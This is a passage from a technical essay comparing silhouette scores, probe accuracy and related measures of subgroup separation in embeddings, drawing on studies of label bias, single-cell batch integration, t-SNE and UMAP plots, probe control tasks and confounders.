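For every point in B, the inequality points the other way. Expanding both sides produces the term ‖x‖² on the left and on the right, and the two cancel. For points in A, this leaves

2(m_A − m_B) · x + k > 0

where k = ‖m_B‖² − ‖m_A‖² + V_B − V_A is the same for all points. For points in B, the sum is negative. The expression is a weighted sum of the coordinates plus a constant, just like the one in a logistic regression, so the points where it equals zero form a flat boundary between the groups.

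The guarantee covers only the points in the sample. Like perfect training accuracy, it is weak evidence about new people if the sample is small and the embedding has many dimensions.

The converse is false. When the six points in the earlier example receive an irrelevant second coordinate of 0 or 20, a vertical line still separates the groups, but two of the points have negative silhouette values.

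The guarantee also fails for ordinary distances, which scikit-learn and most papers use. If group A has 4 members at 0 on a line and 16 at 3, and group B has 16 at 2 and 4 at 5, every point has a positive silhouette value and the score is 0.38. But the groups alternate along the line, so no single threshold separates them. Because group B has the higher average (2.6, compared with 2.4 for A), a logistic-regression probe predicts B for points above 2.5 and gets only 8 of the 40 right, which is worse than chance.

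The proof suggests reporting the share of points with positive silhouette values alongside the mean score. For the two round clouds with centroids 4σ apart, a point has a positive value when it lies on its own group's side of the midpoint. With a large sample, about 97.7% of the values are therefore positive, even in 768 dimensions, where their mean is only 0.005. For the two groups with a shared centroid, half of the values are positive, consistent with a logistic probe performing at chance.

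The share of positive values can't replace a probe, because it depends on a boundary at right angles to the line between the centroids. A probe can tilt its boundary to avoid a noisy direction. In the example with the irrelevant coordinate, only four of the six values are positive, but a tilted boundary classifies all six points correctly.

### Both scores under label bias

*Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (Parikh, Frank and colleagues, 2026) reports both scores while deliberately varying how strongly an encoder separates subgroups. In image segmentation, a model learns from hand-drawn masks which pixels belong to an object. Label bias arises when the masks for one subgroup are systematically wrong, for example because annotators draw outlines too tightly on darker skin.

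Their main experiment used 30,000 photographs of faces, and they shrank the segmentation masks for a chosen share of the women. They trained a segmentation network on the altered data and averaged the encoder's final output over each image to get one vector. They then measured how well these vectors separated women from men. The probe was a logistic regression with five-fold cross-validation. The silhouette score used sex as the label and Euclidean distance as the metric.

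| Women's masks shrunk | Probe accuracy | Silhouette score | Fisher ratio | MMD | Centroid distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 92.9% | 0.137 | 0.352 | 0.095 | 7.54 |
| 25% | 96.8% | 0.346 | 1.292 | 0.178 | 13.42 |
| 50% | 98.0% | 0.412 | 1.818 | 0.153 | 16.84 |
| 100% | 97.9% | 0.536 | 3.100 | 0.292 | 19.04 |

The Fisher ratio compares the variance between groups with the variance within them, and the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures how much two distributions differ. Parikh and colleagues conclude that label bias amplifies subgroup separation. This makes sense because a network can reproduce smaller masks for women only if it has some information about who is a woman. The trend is clear for most of the measures, although MMD fell between 25% and 50%.

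From the first row to the last, the silhouette score rose by a factor of 3.9 and the probe's error rate fell by a factor of 3.4, from 7.1% to 2.1%. Probe accuracy rose by a factor of only 1.05, which exaggerates the disagreement because accuracy can't exceed 100%. The two scores disagree mainly between the last two rows, where the silhouette score rose from 0.412 to 0.536 and accuracy barely changed.

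Under the formulas for two round clouds, an accuracy of 92.9% corresponds to centroids 2.9 standard deviations apart, and 97.9% to 4.1. To produce the observed silhouette scores at those separations, the clouds would need about 13 equal dimensions in the first row and about 2 in the last. Real embeddings aren't round clouds, so these figures are only illustrative. They suggest that label bias moved the groups apart and also made the direction that separates them a much larger part of the total variation. The second change raises the silhouette score far more than accuracy.

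On another dataset, Parikh and colleagues gave one group of brain tumour cell images a light colour tint and paired a growing share of the tinted images with looser outlines. The probe identified the tinted images with 100% accuracy even without bias, because the tint alone distinguishes the group, so its accuracy could not rise as bias increased. It stayed at 100% at every level of bias. The silhouette score was only 0.217 without bias, fell to 0.192 as the share of looser outlines rose to 75%, and then rose to 0.259 at 100%. The Fisher ratio followed the same pattern, falling from 0.614 to 0.495 and then rising to 0.718.

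Parikh and colleagues say that separability on this dataset increases with label bias, but that fits only the final step. They report no margins of error for the scores, and the looser outlines were only about 4% larger, so differences between training runs could explain much of the change in the scores.

The increase is more consistent in Parikh and colleagues' photographs of skin lesions, where they compared lighter with darker skin. As they paired the darker group with looser outlines, the silhouette score rose from 0.041 to 0.086 and then 0.098, and the centroid distance from 6.4 to 8.4 and then 9.6. The Fisher ratio dipped before rising. They also report 100% probe accuracy here, but these photographs lack the tint that explains it for the cells. They assigned skin-tone groups by thresholding a continuous colour measurement, so people just above and just below the threshold look almost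 the same. This makes perfect accuracy surprising, and it is worth checking how the data were split.

*An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) compared probe accuracy with the adjusted Rand index across the layers of two image models. In comparisons like this, accuracy also can't show how layers differ once it reaches its ceiling. Distance-based scores can still change at that point, but so can the probe's log loss, which keeps falling as the groups move apart and the probe becomes more confident. Log loss on held-out data is therefore a better way to track decodability after accuracy reaches 100% than a silhouette score, which may change because of variation unrelated to the group.

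## When the silhouette score misleads

Biologists use silhouette scores to compare embeddings on a large scale. In *Shortcomings of silhouette in single-cell integration benchmarking*, Rautenstrauch and Ohler (2025) examine how well this works in single-cell studies, which measure gene activity in individual cells. Cells from different laboratories, donors or machines often show technical differences, called batch effects. Integration methods are designed to produce embeddings in which cells of the same type lie close together, regardless of batch.

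Researchers evaluate single-cell embeddings with two versions of the silhouette score. The cell type score groups cells by type and rescales the result to (silhouette + 1)/2, so a raw score of 0 becomes 0.5. The batch score groups cells by batch, separately within each cell type. It averages 1 − |s(i)|, where s(i) is the silhouette of cell i, over the cells of each type and then over the types. A score of 1 is supposed to mean that the batches are fully mixed. Rautenstrauch and Ohler found 66 papers in Nature Portfolio journals that used silhouettes to measure batch mixing. An auditor checking whether X-ray embeddings separate hospitals faces much the same problem.

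### Two departures from the original use

Rousseeuw used the silhouette score to compare several groupings of the same data, each produced by a clustering algorithm. The score works well for this in a simulation by Rautenstrauch and Ohler, who generated three clusters of points in two dimensions. K-means scored 0.72 with two clusters, 0.78 with three and 0.62 with four, so the score was highest for the correct number of clusters.

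Single-cell researchers apply the silhouette score to labelled groups instead of groups found by a clustering algorithm, and they compare scores across embeddings, each with its own set of distances. Labelled groups can have shapes that no clustering algorithm would produce, and changing the embedding can change the score without making the groups easier to tell apart.

To show the problem with using silhouette scores to compare embeddings, Rautenstrauch and Ohler simulated two well-separated cell types in three layouts that differ in the distance between the types and the spread of each. The rescaled scores range from 0.77 to 0.93. They consider the three layouts equally valid, because how compact or round a group is in an embedding has no meaningful relationship to the state of the cells. A researcher who used the score to choose between integration methods would still prefer the method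 that scored 0.93.

Very different layouts can also have the same score. In another set of simulations, one layout has two similar cell types, one has strong batch effects that distort the groups, and one is a deliberately extreme case. All three score 0.30, or 0.65 after rescaling.

Suppose, for example, that two cell types come from two batches and form four tight, equally large patches at the corners of a rectangle. The types are 4 units apart horizontally, and the batches are 11 units apart vertically. Half of a cell's own type is in its patch and half is 11 units away, so its mean distance to its own type, a(i), is about 5.5. Half of the other type is 4 units away and half is 11.7 units away, so its mean distance to the other type, b(i), is about 7.85. The silhouette score is 1 − 5.5/7.85, or 0.30. Two overlapping round clouds with centroids a little over two standard deviations apart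 have about the same score. In the rectangle, however, a vertical line separates the cell types without error, and the low score comes entirely from the batch effect.

To study batch mixing, Rautenstrauch and Ohler simulated four samples of a single cell type, arranged in two pairs. They varied the distance between the pairs to represent strong, mild and no batch effects, and the batch scores were 0.98, 0.96 and 0.98, respectively.

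### The nearest-group rule

The batch score fails in this simulation because b(i) depends only on the nearest other group. So a group that overlaps one other group scores as mixed even if it is far from the rest.

Suppose four hospitals, A to D, each contribute the same large number of scans. The scans from A and B overlap completely, and so do those from C and D. Scans are on average 1 unit apart within a pair of hospitals and 10 units apart between pairs. For a scan from A, a(i) is 1 and the nearest other hospital is B, so b(i) is also 1. The silhouette value is therefore 0, and the batch score is a perfect 1. Both would stay the same if the pairs were 1,000 units apart.

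An auditor who computed an ordinary silhouette score for these hospitals would also get 0, and might conclude that the embeddings don't separate them. A probe could separate the pairs and choose at random within each, giving 50% accuracy instead of the 25% expected by chance. The problem can arise only with three or more subgroups, such as several hospitals, age bands or racial groups.

Rautenstrauch and Ohler's preprint, *Metrics Matter*, suggests that researchers overlooked the problem because they first applied these batch scores to small datasets without nested batch effects. Nested batches, which fall into groups such as several donors at each of several sites, are now common.

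An older version of the batch score puts all cells from a batch into one group, regardless of cell type. Rautenstrauch and Ohler advise against it because a batch with several cell types inevitably forms an irregular group. In their simulation, an integrated and an unintegrated embedding scored within 0.02 of each other.

This older version also often averages the silhouette values before taking the absolute value, so positive and negative values can cancel. In the previous section's example of a tight group and a broad group with the same centroid, the values were about 0.55 and −0.25. Averaging first gives a mixing score of 0.85, while taking absolute values first gives 0.60.

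### Bone marrow, lung and breast cells

Rautenstrauch and Ohler then compared embeddings of real cells that had been integrated to different degrees. Their main example used four bone marrow samples from two sites, taken from a 2021 competition dataset. For the lung and breast atlases, they compared the atlases' own integrated embeddings with unintegrated data and with a simple partial correction.

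| Data | Cells | Batch score | Cell type score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bone marrow, four samples | 24,704 | Wrong order, with higher scores for some worse embeddings | Almost the same for no integration and partial integration |
| Human Lung Cell Atlas | 584,944 | Right order, but small differences | Similar for partial and full integration |
| Human Breast Cell Atlas | 51,367 | Reversed order, with the highest score for the worst integration | Right order |

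The breast atlas has well-separated cell types and limited batch effects, which is close to the situation the silhouette score was designed for. The cell type silhouette score ranked the embeddings as expected, but the batch silhouette score ranked the same embeddings backwards, so one version of the score can fail when the other works.

With real cells, the correct ranking of embeddings is partly a judgement. Rautenstrauch and Ohler treat differences between healthy donors as negligible noise, but the breast atlas donors were women of diverse genetic ancestry, and some differences between them may be biological. However, the simulations don't depend on that assumption, and other measures of mixing ranked the real embeddings in the expected order. The evidence against the batch score is therefore strong, but it is weaker against the cell type score, which on real data mainly failed to distinguish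 embeddings rather than ranking them backwards.

### Pairwise scores

With three or more subgroups, the simplest remedy is to compute a separate silhouette score for each pair. *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation in Transformer* (Marques, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026) describes software that does this for words with several meanings, such as "current" in physics, finance and geography. The software collects a language model's vectors for the word in each field and scores two fields at a time.

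Scoring all three fields together lowers the scores of two fields that lie close together, but it doesn't inflate the score of an isolated third field, contrary to the claim that the third field looks artificially clean by comparison. A point's silhouette value rises with b(i), its mean distance to the nearest other group. Pooling uses the smallest b(i) available, so the pooled value equals the lowest of the point's pairwise values and hides its separation from more distant groups.

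For the four hospitals, the pairwise scores are 0 for A and B, 0 for C and D, and 0.9 for each of the other four pairs. These scores show that A overlaps with B and C overlaps with D, which the average of the six scores, 0.6, would hide.

The number of pairs grows quickly, from 6 with 4 groups to 45 with 10 and 231 with 22, so some pairs will score well by chance. The toolkit has no permutation test or minimum sample size, and Marques and colleagues leave both to the user. Pairwise scoring also doesn't fix the problem of irregular shapes. The rectangle example has only two cell types, so its pairwise score is the same misleading 0.30.

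### Measures of mixing

Rautenstrauch and Ohler propose a corrected batch score, the batch-removal-adapted silhouette (BRAS), which replaces b(i) with the average distance to all points in all other groups. For a scan from hospital A, this average is (1 + 10 + 10)/3 = 7, so the silhouette value is 1 − 1/7, or 0.86, and the mixing score falls from 1 to 0.14. Rautenstrauch and Ohler made cosine distance the default because they found that it distinguished their embeddings better than Euclidean distance did. The scib-metrics package also offers a stricter version that uses the furthest group.

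BRAS ranked all of Rautenstrauch and Ohler's real and simulated gene-activity data correctly. But they developed it in response to failures on some of the same data, so tests by other researchers would be more convincing.

BRAS can miss a small group because the new b(i) is an average over points. Suppose two overlapping hospitals contribute 1,000 scans each, and a third hospital, ten times as far away, contributes 10. The overlapping hospitals' b(i) rises only from 1 to 1.09, and the overall mixing score is still 0.91. The version that uses the furthest group would give a score of 0.10, which reveals the third hospital. But a single distant group can largely determine that version's score even when all the others are well mixed.

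Another approach is to check which batches appear among each cell's nearest neighbours. CiLISI, one such measure, estimates the effective number of batches near a cell, separately for each cell type. It also ranked Rautenstrauch and Ohler's embeddings correctly, but its scores differed noticeably from those of BRAS on the lung atlas. Rautenstrauch and Ohler attribute this to CiLISI's focus on local mixing, whereas BRAS is less sensitive to local differences in composition.

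In *A Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Batch Integration Metrics and sBEE*, Myradov and colleagues (2026) report that benchmarks often rank integration methods differently depending on the measure. Their own measure, sBEE, combines a distance-based component with a neighbour-based one. According to the scib-metrics documentation for *scib_metrics.sbee*, the first compares a cell's distances to cells of the same type in its own batch with its distances to those in other batches. The second compares the mix of batches among the cell's neighbours with the overall mix for that cell type. sBEE takes the harmonic mean of the two so that a good result on one doesn't hide a bad result on the other. For example, components of 1 and 0.2 give 0.33, while an ordinary average would give 0.6.

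### The adjusted Rand index after clustering

For cell types, Rautenstrauch and Ohler recommend clustering each embedding and comparing the clusters with the labels, using the adjusted Rand index or a similar measure. The groups don't have to be round, at least if the clustering algorithm can find irregular clusters. This method ranked their embeddings as expected.

The result depends on how the researcher chooses the clusters. Rautenstrauch and Ohler followed a common practice of running the clustering algorithm at many settings that produce different numbers of clusters, and keeping the setting with the highest index. This uses the labels to choose the clusters, which biases the index upward. In the supplement to their preprint, they report that the best setting for one bone marrow embedding produced 12 clusters, although the data had 22 labelled cell types. When they allowed only settings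 that produced within 20% of the true number of clusters, the ranking of embeddings changed in several cases.

The index also measures subgroup information poorly if the subgroups don't form clusters. With two equal groups and two equal clusters, it is approximately (2p − 1)², where p is the share of points in the matching cluster. A flat boundary divides the two overlapping clouds with 77% accuracy, so their index is only about 0.30 even if the clustering algorithm puts its boundary in the best possible place. If the clusters correspond to something else, such as which X-ray machine was used, the index is close to 0.

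Rautenstrauch and Ohler ask researchers to stop using unadjusted silhouette scores in these benchmarks, but practice has only partly changed. *Stack*, which presents a model of single-cell data, uses BRAS for batch mixing but the ordinary silhouette score for cell types. *Cross-dataset annotation harmonization for cell-type hierarchy construction* defines its batch score with the nearest-batch rule.

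Combining several measures into a total can make a small difference in silhouette scores look important. *A harmonized single-cell RNA-seq atlas of human localized and metastatic prostate cancers* used ten measures, including BRAS and the cell type silhouette, to help choose its integration method. It first rescaled each measure so that the worst method scored 0 and the best scored 1. If the cell type silhouette ranged only from 0.60 to 0.62 across methods, rescaling would stretch that 0.02 gap to 1. The cell type silhouette is one of five measures that together make up 60% of the total, so the gap could change a method's total by 0.12. The atlas also provides the unscaled scores, which are safer to interpret.

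In their preprint, Rautenstrauch and Ohler also recommend always scoring the unintegrated data as a baseline. A batch score of 0.98 is much less impressive if the data had nearly the same score before integration.

### Two language models and one difference in scores

Comparisons between language models have the same weakness. In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) computed label-based silhouette scores for toxic and non-toxic online comments. The score was 0.245 for embeddings from Qwen-0.6B, a base model not trained to follow instructions, and 0.198 for embeddings from Qwen-4B-Instruct, which was trained to do so. Sahoo and colleagues interpret the 19% drop as an effect of alignment, the training that makes a model follow instructions and human preferences.

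The comparison can't support that conclusion, because the instruction-tuned model has 4 billion parameters and the base model has 0.6 billion. Any effect of instruction tuning can't be separated from the effect of size, and the two could work in opposite directions. A better test would compare the base and instruction-tuned versions of the same 4-billion-parameter model, then repeat the comparison for several other models.

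Even with models of equal size, a lower score wouldn't necessarily mean that the embeddings contain less information about toxicity. Under the previous section's formula for round clouds, the score would fall from 0.245 to 0.198 if the average squared distance within groups were 36% larger and the distance between the centroids stayed the same. That extra variation could come from the comments' topic or style.

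The 19% drop also depends on the scale. On the rescaled version that single-cell researchers use, the two scores become 0.62 and 0.60, a drop of 4%. Sahoo and colleagues give no margin of error for either score, so it is unclear how much of the gap would remain with a different sample of comments.

Comparing silhouette scores for different labels on the same embeddings is safer than comparing scores across embeddings, because the distances stay the same. If a model's silhouette score is 0.20 for toxicity and 0.02 for the author's sex, with two groups of similar size in each case, toxicity accounts for more of the variation in that model's embeddings.

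### Scores from t-SNE and UMAP plots

Researchers often reduce embeddings to two dimensions for plotting, using UMAP or the similar method t-SNE. Some then compute silhouette scores from the positions in the plot. For example, *Single‐cell transcriptomics redefines focal neuroendocrine differentiation as a distinct prostate cancer pathology* compares integration methods by silhouette scores from two-dimensional UMAP coordinates. Neither UMAP nor t-SNE tries to preserve all distances, so such scores can differ because of the reduction as well as the embeddings themselves.

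Bergam and colleagues prove that the silhouette score of a t-SNE plot can give no information about the score of the original data. Their result covers any even number of points, at least four, split into two equal groups. For any value between 0 and 1, there is such a dataset with that silhouette score for which t-SNE can produce a plot with a score of 1. This plot is an optimal solution by t-SNE's own criterion, so it isn't the result of a failed run.

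The proof relies on how t-SNE measures similarity. For each point i, it gives every other point j a share

exp(−d_ij² / 2σ_i²) / Σ_k exp(−d_ik² / 2σ_i²)

where d_ij is the distance between i and j, the sum runs over all points other than i, and σ_i sets how far the point's neighbourhood extends. Adding a constant C to every squared distance multiplies the numerator and every term of the sum by the same factor, exp(−C / 2σ_i²), which cancels. The method chooses σ_i from the shares themselves, so σ_i doesn't change either. t-SNE therefore receives exactly the same similarities and has exactly the same possible plots.

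The six points on a line from the earlier examples show the cancellation. With 2σ² = 10, the point at 0 gives the point at 1 a share of 0.53. Adding 100 to every squared distance leaves that share unchanged but lowers the silhouette score from 0.725 to 0.10. Irrelevant dimensions have much the same effect, so a t-SNE plot can show clear groups in an embedding with a silhouette score close to 0.

The six points still form two separable groups, so the plot shows a real pattern that the original silhouette score mostly misses. But the theorem rules out using the plot's score to estimate how compact or far apart the groups are in the embedding.

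Bergam and colleagues also found that t-SNE can be unstable when all distances are nearly equal, as they often are in high dimensions. They took 200 points that were all the same distance from one another, changed the squared distances by at most 1%, and got very different plots. They chose these changes deliberately, and random noise would be much less likely to produce any particular plot. In another experiment, adding a single point at the mean of two high-dimensional groups made the two clusters in the plot disappear. One extra point among many would hardly change the silhouette score of the original data.

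The theorem covers only t-SNE, but UMAP has a similar property. Before calculating similarities, UMAP subtracts the distance to a point's nearest neighbour from that point's distances to its neighbours, so adding the same constant to every distance, rather than to every squared distance, leaves the similarities unchanged.

### When UMAP helps

Simulations by Dalmaijer and colleagues give the best argument for computing silhouette scores after UMAP. None of their unprocessed datasets with real groups passed the cut-off of 0.5. After UMAP, k-means clusters passed it when the groups differed by 0.8 standard deviations on two-thirds of the features, compared with 2.1 after multidimensional scaling. With UMAP, a difference of 1.3 standard deviations on at least one-third of the features was also enough.

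If the features were uncorrelated, a difference of 0.8 standard deviations on 10 of the 15 would let a flat boundary classify about 90% of points correctly, but the formula for round clouds gives a silhouette score of only 0.09. These figures are rough because Dalmaijer and colleagues' features were partly correlated.

UMAP made the groups look better separated by silhouette score, but it didn't help k-means find them. The adjusted Rand index between the k-means clusters and the true groups was about the same with and without UMAP. HDBSCAN, an algorithm that looks for dense regions and leaves sparse points unassigned, performed well only after UMAP.

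UMAP also distorted the distances between groups. It tended to move centroids closer together if they were originally less than 3 units apart and further apart if they were more than 4 units apart. Silhouette scores computed after UMAP can therefore exaggerate the difference between a dataset with moderately separated groups and one with clearly separated groups.

With HDBSCAN, the silhouette score after UMAP exceeded 0.5 even when the groups differed by only 0.3 standard deviations on each of the 15 features. If those features were uncorrelated, the best linear boundary would misclassify more than a quarter of the points. A score above 0.5 may have been a useful sign that groups existed, but it greatly overstated how separate they were.

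Dalmaijer and colleagues checked for false positives on single clouds of 120 points with two features and didn't apply UMAP, so their check doesn't show whether 0.5 is a safe cut-off after UMAP. Their results for small samples give some reason for caution even without UMAP. When two equal groups were only 1 unit apart, k-means clusters passed the cut-off in 22% of runs with 10 points, 7% with 20 points and none with 40 or more. If the clusters had passed because of the real groups, they should have passed more often in larger samples. They more likely passed because of chance gaps between a few points, which can also occur in a single cloud.

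UMAP's settings can also affect the silhouette score. *The Known and Unknown*, which clusters plastic additives by their effects on genes, reports that cluster quality depended heavily on UMAP and k-means, both of which involve randomness. With the paper's initial UMAP settings, silhouette scores were low and sometimes negative for every number of clusters. Trying other settings until the score improves biases it upward, just as trying several scalings does.

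Marques and colleagues avoid these problems by computing silhouette scores from the full vectors and using two-dimensional plots only as illustrations. A researcher who scores a plot can still run a valid permutation test for known subgroups by holding the plot fixed and shuffling the labels, as long as the labels were not used to fit UMAP or choose its settings.

*High-content morphological profiling by Cell Painting in 3D spheroids*, a study of how drugs change the appearance of small balls of cells, ran k-means on a UMAP plot and tested the adjusted Rand index against 1,000 shuffles of the drugs' known target pathways. It reported the silhouette score only as a descriptive statistic. A significant result from this kind of test is evidence that the labels are related to positions in the plot, but the distances between groups in the plot are a poor guide to their distances in the embedding.

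## What probe accuracy leaves undecided

If a probe predicts the sex of new patients from their embeddings with 90% accuracy, and a permutation test rules out chance, then sex is decodable from these embeddings. The accuracy doesn't show why, and each possible explanation needs a separate check. The accuracy may come mostly from what the probe learned in its own training rather than from how the encoder represents sex. The probe may also be relying on a confounder such as the hospital. Or sex may be so obvious in the images that any encoder, even an untrained one, would preserve it.

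### Control tasks

In the late 2010s, researchers often used small neural networks as probes of language models. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, asked how much of these probes' accuracy came from the embeddings and how much from the probes' own capacity to learn. Their main task was part-of-speech tagging, where the probe receives the vector for one word in a sentence and picks one of 45 tags, such as singular noun. The vectors came from the language model ELMo.

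For comparison, they built a *control task*. They gave every distinct word a random tag and used that tag wherever the word occurred, so "dog" might always be tagged as a verb. Because the tags are unrelated to grammar, a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Most words in the test sentences also occur in the training sentences, so memorised tags are still correct on held-out data. A simple permutation test, which shuffles tags across individual occurrences, would not detect this memorisation because it breaks the link between word and tag.

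Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 points |
| Network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points |
| Network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 points |

The large network beats the linear probe by 0.1 points on real tags and by 21.6 points on random ones. Its 97.3% accuracy on real tags is therefore weak evidence that the vectors encode grammar, since a probe that memorises so well could score highly by learning each word's usual tag. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 points against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest this may be because words are easier to identify from the first layer.

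That explanation points to a weakness in selectivity, which depends on the embedding as well as the probe. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a new kind of probe scored about 94% on real tags and 74% on random ones, making it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper traces the contradiction to the assumption that accuracy on random tags depends on the probe alone. A probe can memorise a word's tag only if the vector identifies the word, so an embedding that preserves word identity well will lower the selectivity of any probe trained on it.

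*Probing Classifiers* notes that control tasks are harder to apply to labels for whole sentences, and the same is true of labels for patients. If no patient is in both the training and test sets, memorising random patient labels doesn't help on the test set, so control accuracy stays near 50% for any probe.

Control tasks become useful again when something else recurs on both sides of the train/test split, such as a hospital or a sentence template. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether a hidden state from a language model's written reasoning recovers the right answer when the researchers patch it into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by using position alone. One control gives all states at the same position one random label. Another shuffles the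 real labels among states at the same position, which leaves position as the only useful clue. The real probes' AUC averaged 0.28 higher than the second control's in one model and 0.26 higher in another, so they were using more than position.

### Confounders

Suppose hospital A contributes 800 women and 200 men, and hospital B contributes 200 women and 800 men. A probe that detects only the hospital can predict sex with 80% accuracy. Splitting the data by patient won't reveal this, because the training and test sets have the same imbalance.

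One check is to train a classifier on the suspected confounders alone. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) does this for probes meant to detect benchmark contamination, which occurs when test questions appear in a language model's training data. These probes try to separate texts that were in the training data from texts that weren't. In WikiMIA, a common dataset for this purpose, the training texts describe older events than the other texts, so the two sets also differ in topic and vocabulary. Braun's baseline classifier used surface features such as text length, punctuation, short character sequences and averaged word vectors from before the model's first layer. It reached a balanced accuracy of about 0.86. A probe that did equally well on the model's activations would be no evidence that the model had memorized any of the texts.

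Subtracting the baseline's accuracy from the probe's doesn't reliably measure what the model contributes. Braun simulated texts that differed only on the surface, with no memory involved, and tested whether the largest difference in accuracy at any layer was significant. The false positive rate should have been 5%. It was 3% when the baseline had 96 features, the same number as the simulated embeddings, but 53% with 400 features and 99% with 1,200. Extra features make a classifier harder to train on the same number of texts, so the baseline's accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.57. This made the embeddings appear to contain information beyond the surface differences.

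An auditor can avoid the subtraction by matching the samples. For the two hospitals, the auditor could keep 200 women and 200 men from each. Knowing the hospital then predicts sex with only 50% accuracy, so any accuracy above that must come from something else. The drawback is that this discards 1,200 of the 2,000 patients.

Braun compared texts from the training and held-out portions of the Pile, a large text collection, for two models and two kinds of text. The surface baseline scored between 0.49 and 0.52, and Braun's probe-based test found no sign of memory. Random assignment matches the two groups even better. Other researchers had added a random part of a test file to a model's training data, and the baseline scored about 0.51 on that file. One of Braun's four tests on the file gave p = 0.0075, but this rose to 0.0745 after Braun accounted for uncertainty in a correction that the test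 subtracts.

Matching can't balance a confounder that nobody recorded, and the auditor has to decide which variables count as confounders. Women's chests are smaller on average, so matching patients on chest size would lower a probe's accuracy for sex. That makes sense if the question is whether the embedding contains anything about sex beyond size, but not if the concern is that a diagnostic model could treat women differently, since it could do so based on size.

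### Untrained encoders and raw inputs

Researchers often interpret high probe accuracy as evidence of what an encoder learned in training. Rahbar (2026), in *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining*, tested this interpretation with brain scans of 546 people from six sites, using a logistic-regression probe to predict the site. Rahbar corrected balanced accuracy for chance, so 0 means guessing and 1 means perfect. With six sites, a score of 0.95 corresponds to a balanced accuracy of about 96%.

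| Input to the probe | Score for site |
|---|---|
| Encoder pretrained on brain scans | 0.948 |
| Encoder pretrained on CT scans | 0.926 |
| Same architecture with random weights | 0.956 |
| Raw scan shrunk to 12 × 12 × 12 voxels | 0.95 |

The last figure comes from a smaller sample of 331 people and a single split, but the conclusion hardly depends on it. Pretraining did not create the site signal. Differences between the people scanned at each site don't seem to explain it either, since the scores kept at least 95% of their value after Rahbar removed the effects of age, sex and diagnosis from the embeddings. Unrecorded differences, such as how much people moved in the scanner, could still contribute.

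The site remains just as decodable, and a classifier trained on these embeddings could still rely on it. The remedy is different, though, because cleaner pretraining data won't remove a signal that even random weights preserve. Someone would have to remove it from the scans or the embeddings.

Rahbar also looked for cases where pretraining did help, by comparing pretrained and untrained encoders on sex, age and diagnosis at five depths. On a single split, the pretrained encoders scored at least 0.05 higher in five of 30 comparisons. The largest gap was for diagnosis, where the pretrained encoder scored 0.241 and the untrained one 0.084. Averaged over 50 splits, that gap shrank to 0.023, and pretraining still led by at least 0.05 in only one of the 30 comparisons. But all the encoders predicted these attributes weakly, so the study might have missed a real but modest benefit.

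Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026), in *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, ran similar controls on six models of electrical brain activity. For half the models, random weights matched or beat pretrained ones at classifying sleep stages and emotions. A much simpler baseline, logistic regression on the signal's power in five frequency bands, did at least as well as every model on emotions and imagined movements.

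An encoder can make a label harder to read. On one dataset of imagined movements, the final output of Jeon and colleagues' own model gave an AUC of 0.507, compared with 0.741 for the frequency bands. An early stage of the same model gave 0.708, so most of the loss happened after that stage.

The raw-input comparison works best when the raw input scores high. If the raw input scores low, the encoder may only have made the information easier for a linear probe to read, as ResNet-50 did.

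### Readable factors that explain little of the embedding

Linear probes can reach high accuracy on untrained encoders because each number the encoder produces is a different random function of the input. With enough such functions, some weighted sum of them comes close to almost any smooth function of the input. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) prove a version of this and examine what a successful linear probe shows about how an embedding is organised.

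These results are for regression rather than classification. The probe predicts a quantity, such as an object's position, and is scored by R², the share of that quantity's variance that its predictions explain. An R² of 0.88 therefore does not mean that 88% of the predictions are correct.

The first simulation generated all its data from two hidden factors, each a random number between −1 and 1. A small neural network received 256 random cosine features of these factors, and a linear probe predicted the factors from the network's output. When the network's weights were random, the probe's R² was close to 1 once the network was about 100 units wide.

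Next, they ran the regression backwards and predicted the embedding from the factors. The reverse R² is the share of the embedding's total variance that a linear function of the factors explains. If an embedding contains *k* factors with variance 1 and *M* unrelated directions with variance s², it equals

k / (k + s²M)

If an embedding has 2 factors and 766 unrelated directions of equal variance, a probe can read both factors perfectly, but the reverse R² is 0.003. In the simulation, the reverse R² for random networks levelled off at about 0.2, so about 80% of the variation in the output did not follow the factors linearly, even though the factors were fully readable.

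Training the networks to report the factors changed this, by an amount that depended on whether training penalized large weights. At a width of 1,024, networks trained with and without the penalty both had a probe R² of 1.000, so the probe's score did not distinguish them. The reverse R² was 0.99 with the penalty and 0.78 without it. According to Kutluozen and colleagues, this is because reading a factor from a direction with little variance takes large weights, so the penalty pushes the factors into directions with more variance.

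Probe accuracy and the silhouette score differ in much the same way. For two equal groups that form round clouds, with the group label as the only factor, the reverse R² is

(δ²/4) / (dσ² + δ²/4)

With centroids four standard deviations apart in 768 dimensions, this is 0.005, the same as the silhouette score calculated earlier for those clouds. The two measures are nearly equal whenever both are small.

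Kutluozen and colleagues propose reporting three diagnostics alongside a probe. The first is the reverse R², which they compare with a ceiling because *r* factors can explain at most the variance in the embedding's *r* highest-variance directions. For the second, spectral concentration, they rescale those *r* directions to equal variance and average the share of each one's variance that the factors explain linearly. This shows whether the factors lie along the embedding's main directions, regardless of how much variance each direction has. For the third, they train the probe under one condition and test it under another.

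A test on DINOv3, an image encoder, used 10,000 scenes in each of two visual styles, underwater and Wild West, with people and animals in matching layouts. The probes predicted 12 position coordinates from the encoder's embeddings.

| Measure | Pretrained | Random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Probe R² | 0.88 | 0.33 |
| Reverse R² | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Reverse R² as a share of its ceiling (underwater scenes) | 0.35 | 0.05 |
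| Correlation of predicted and true positions, same style | 0.91 | 0.51 |
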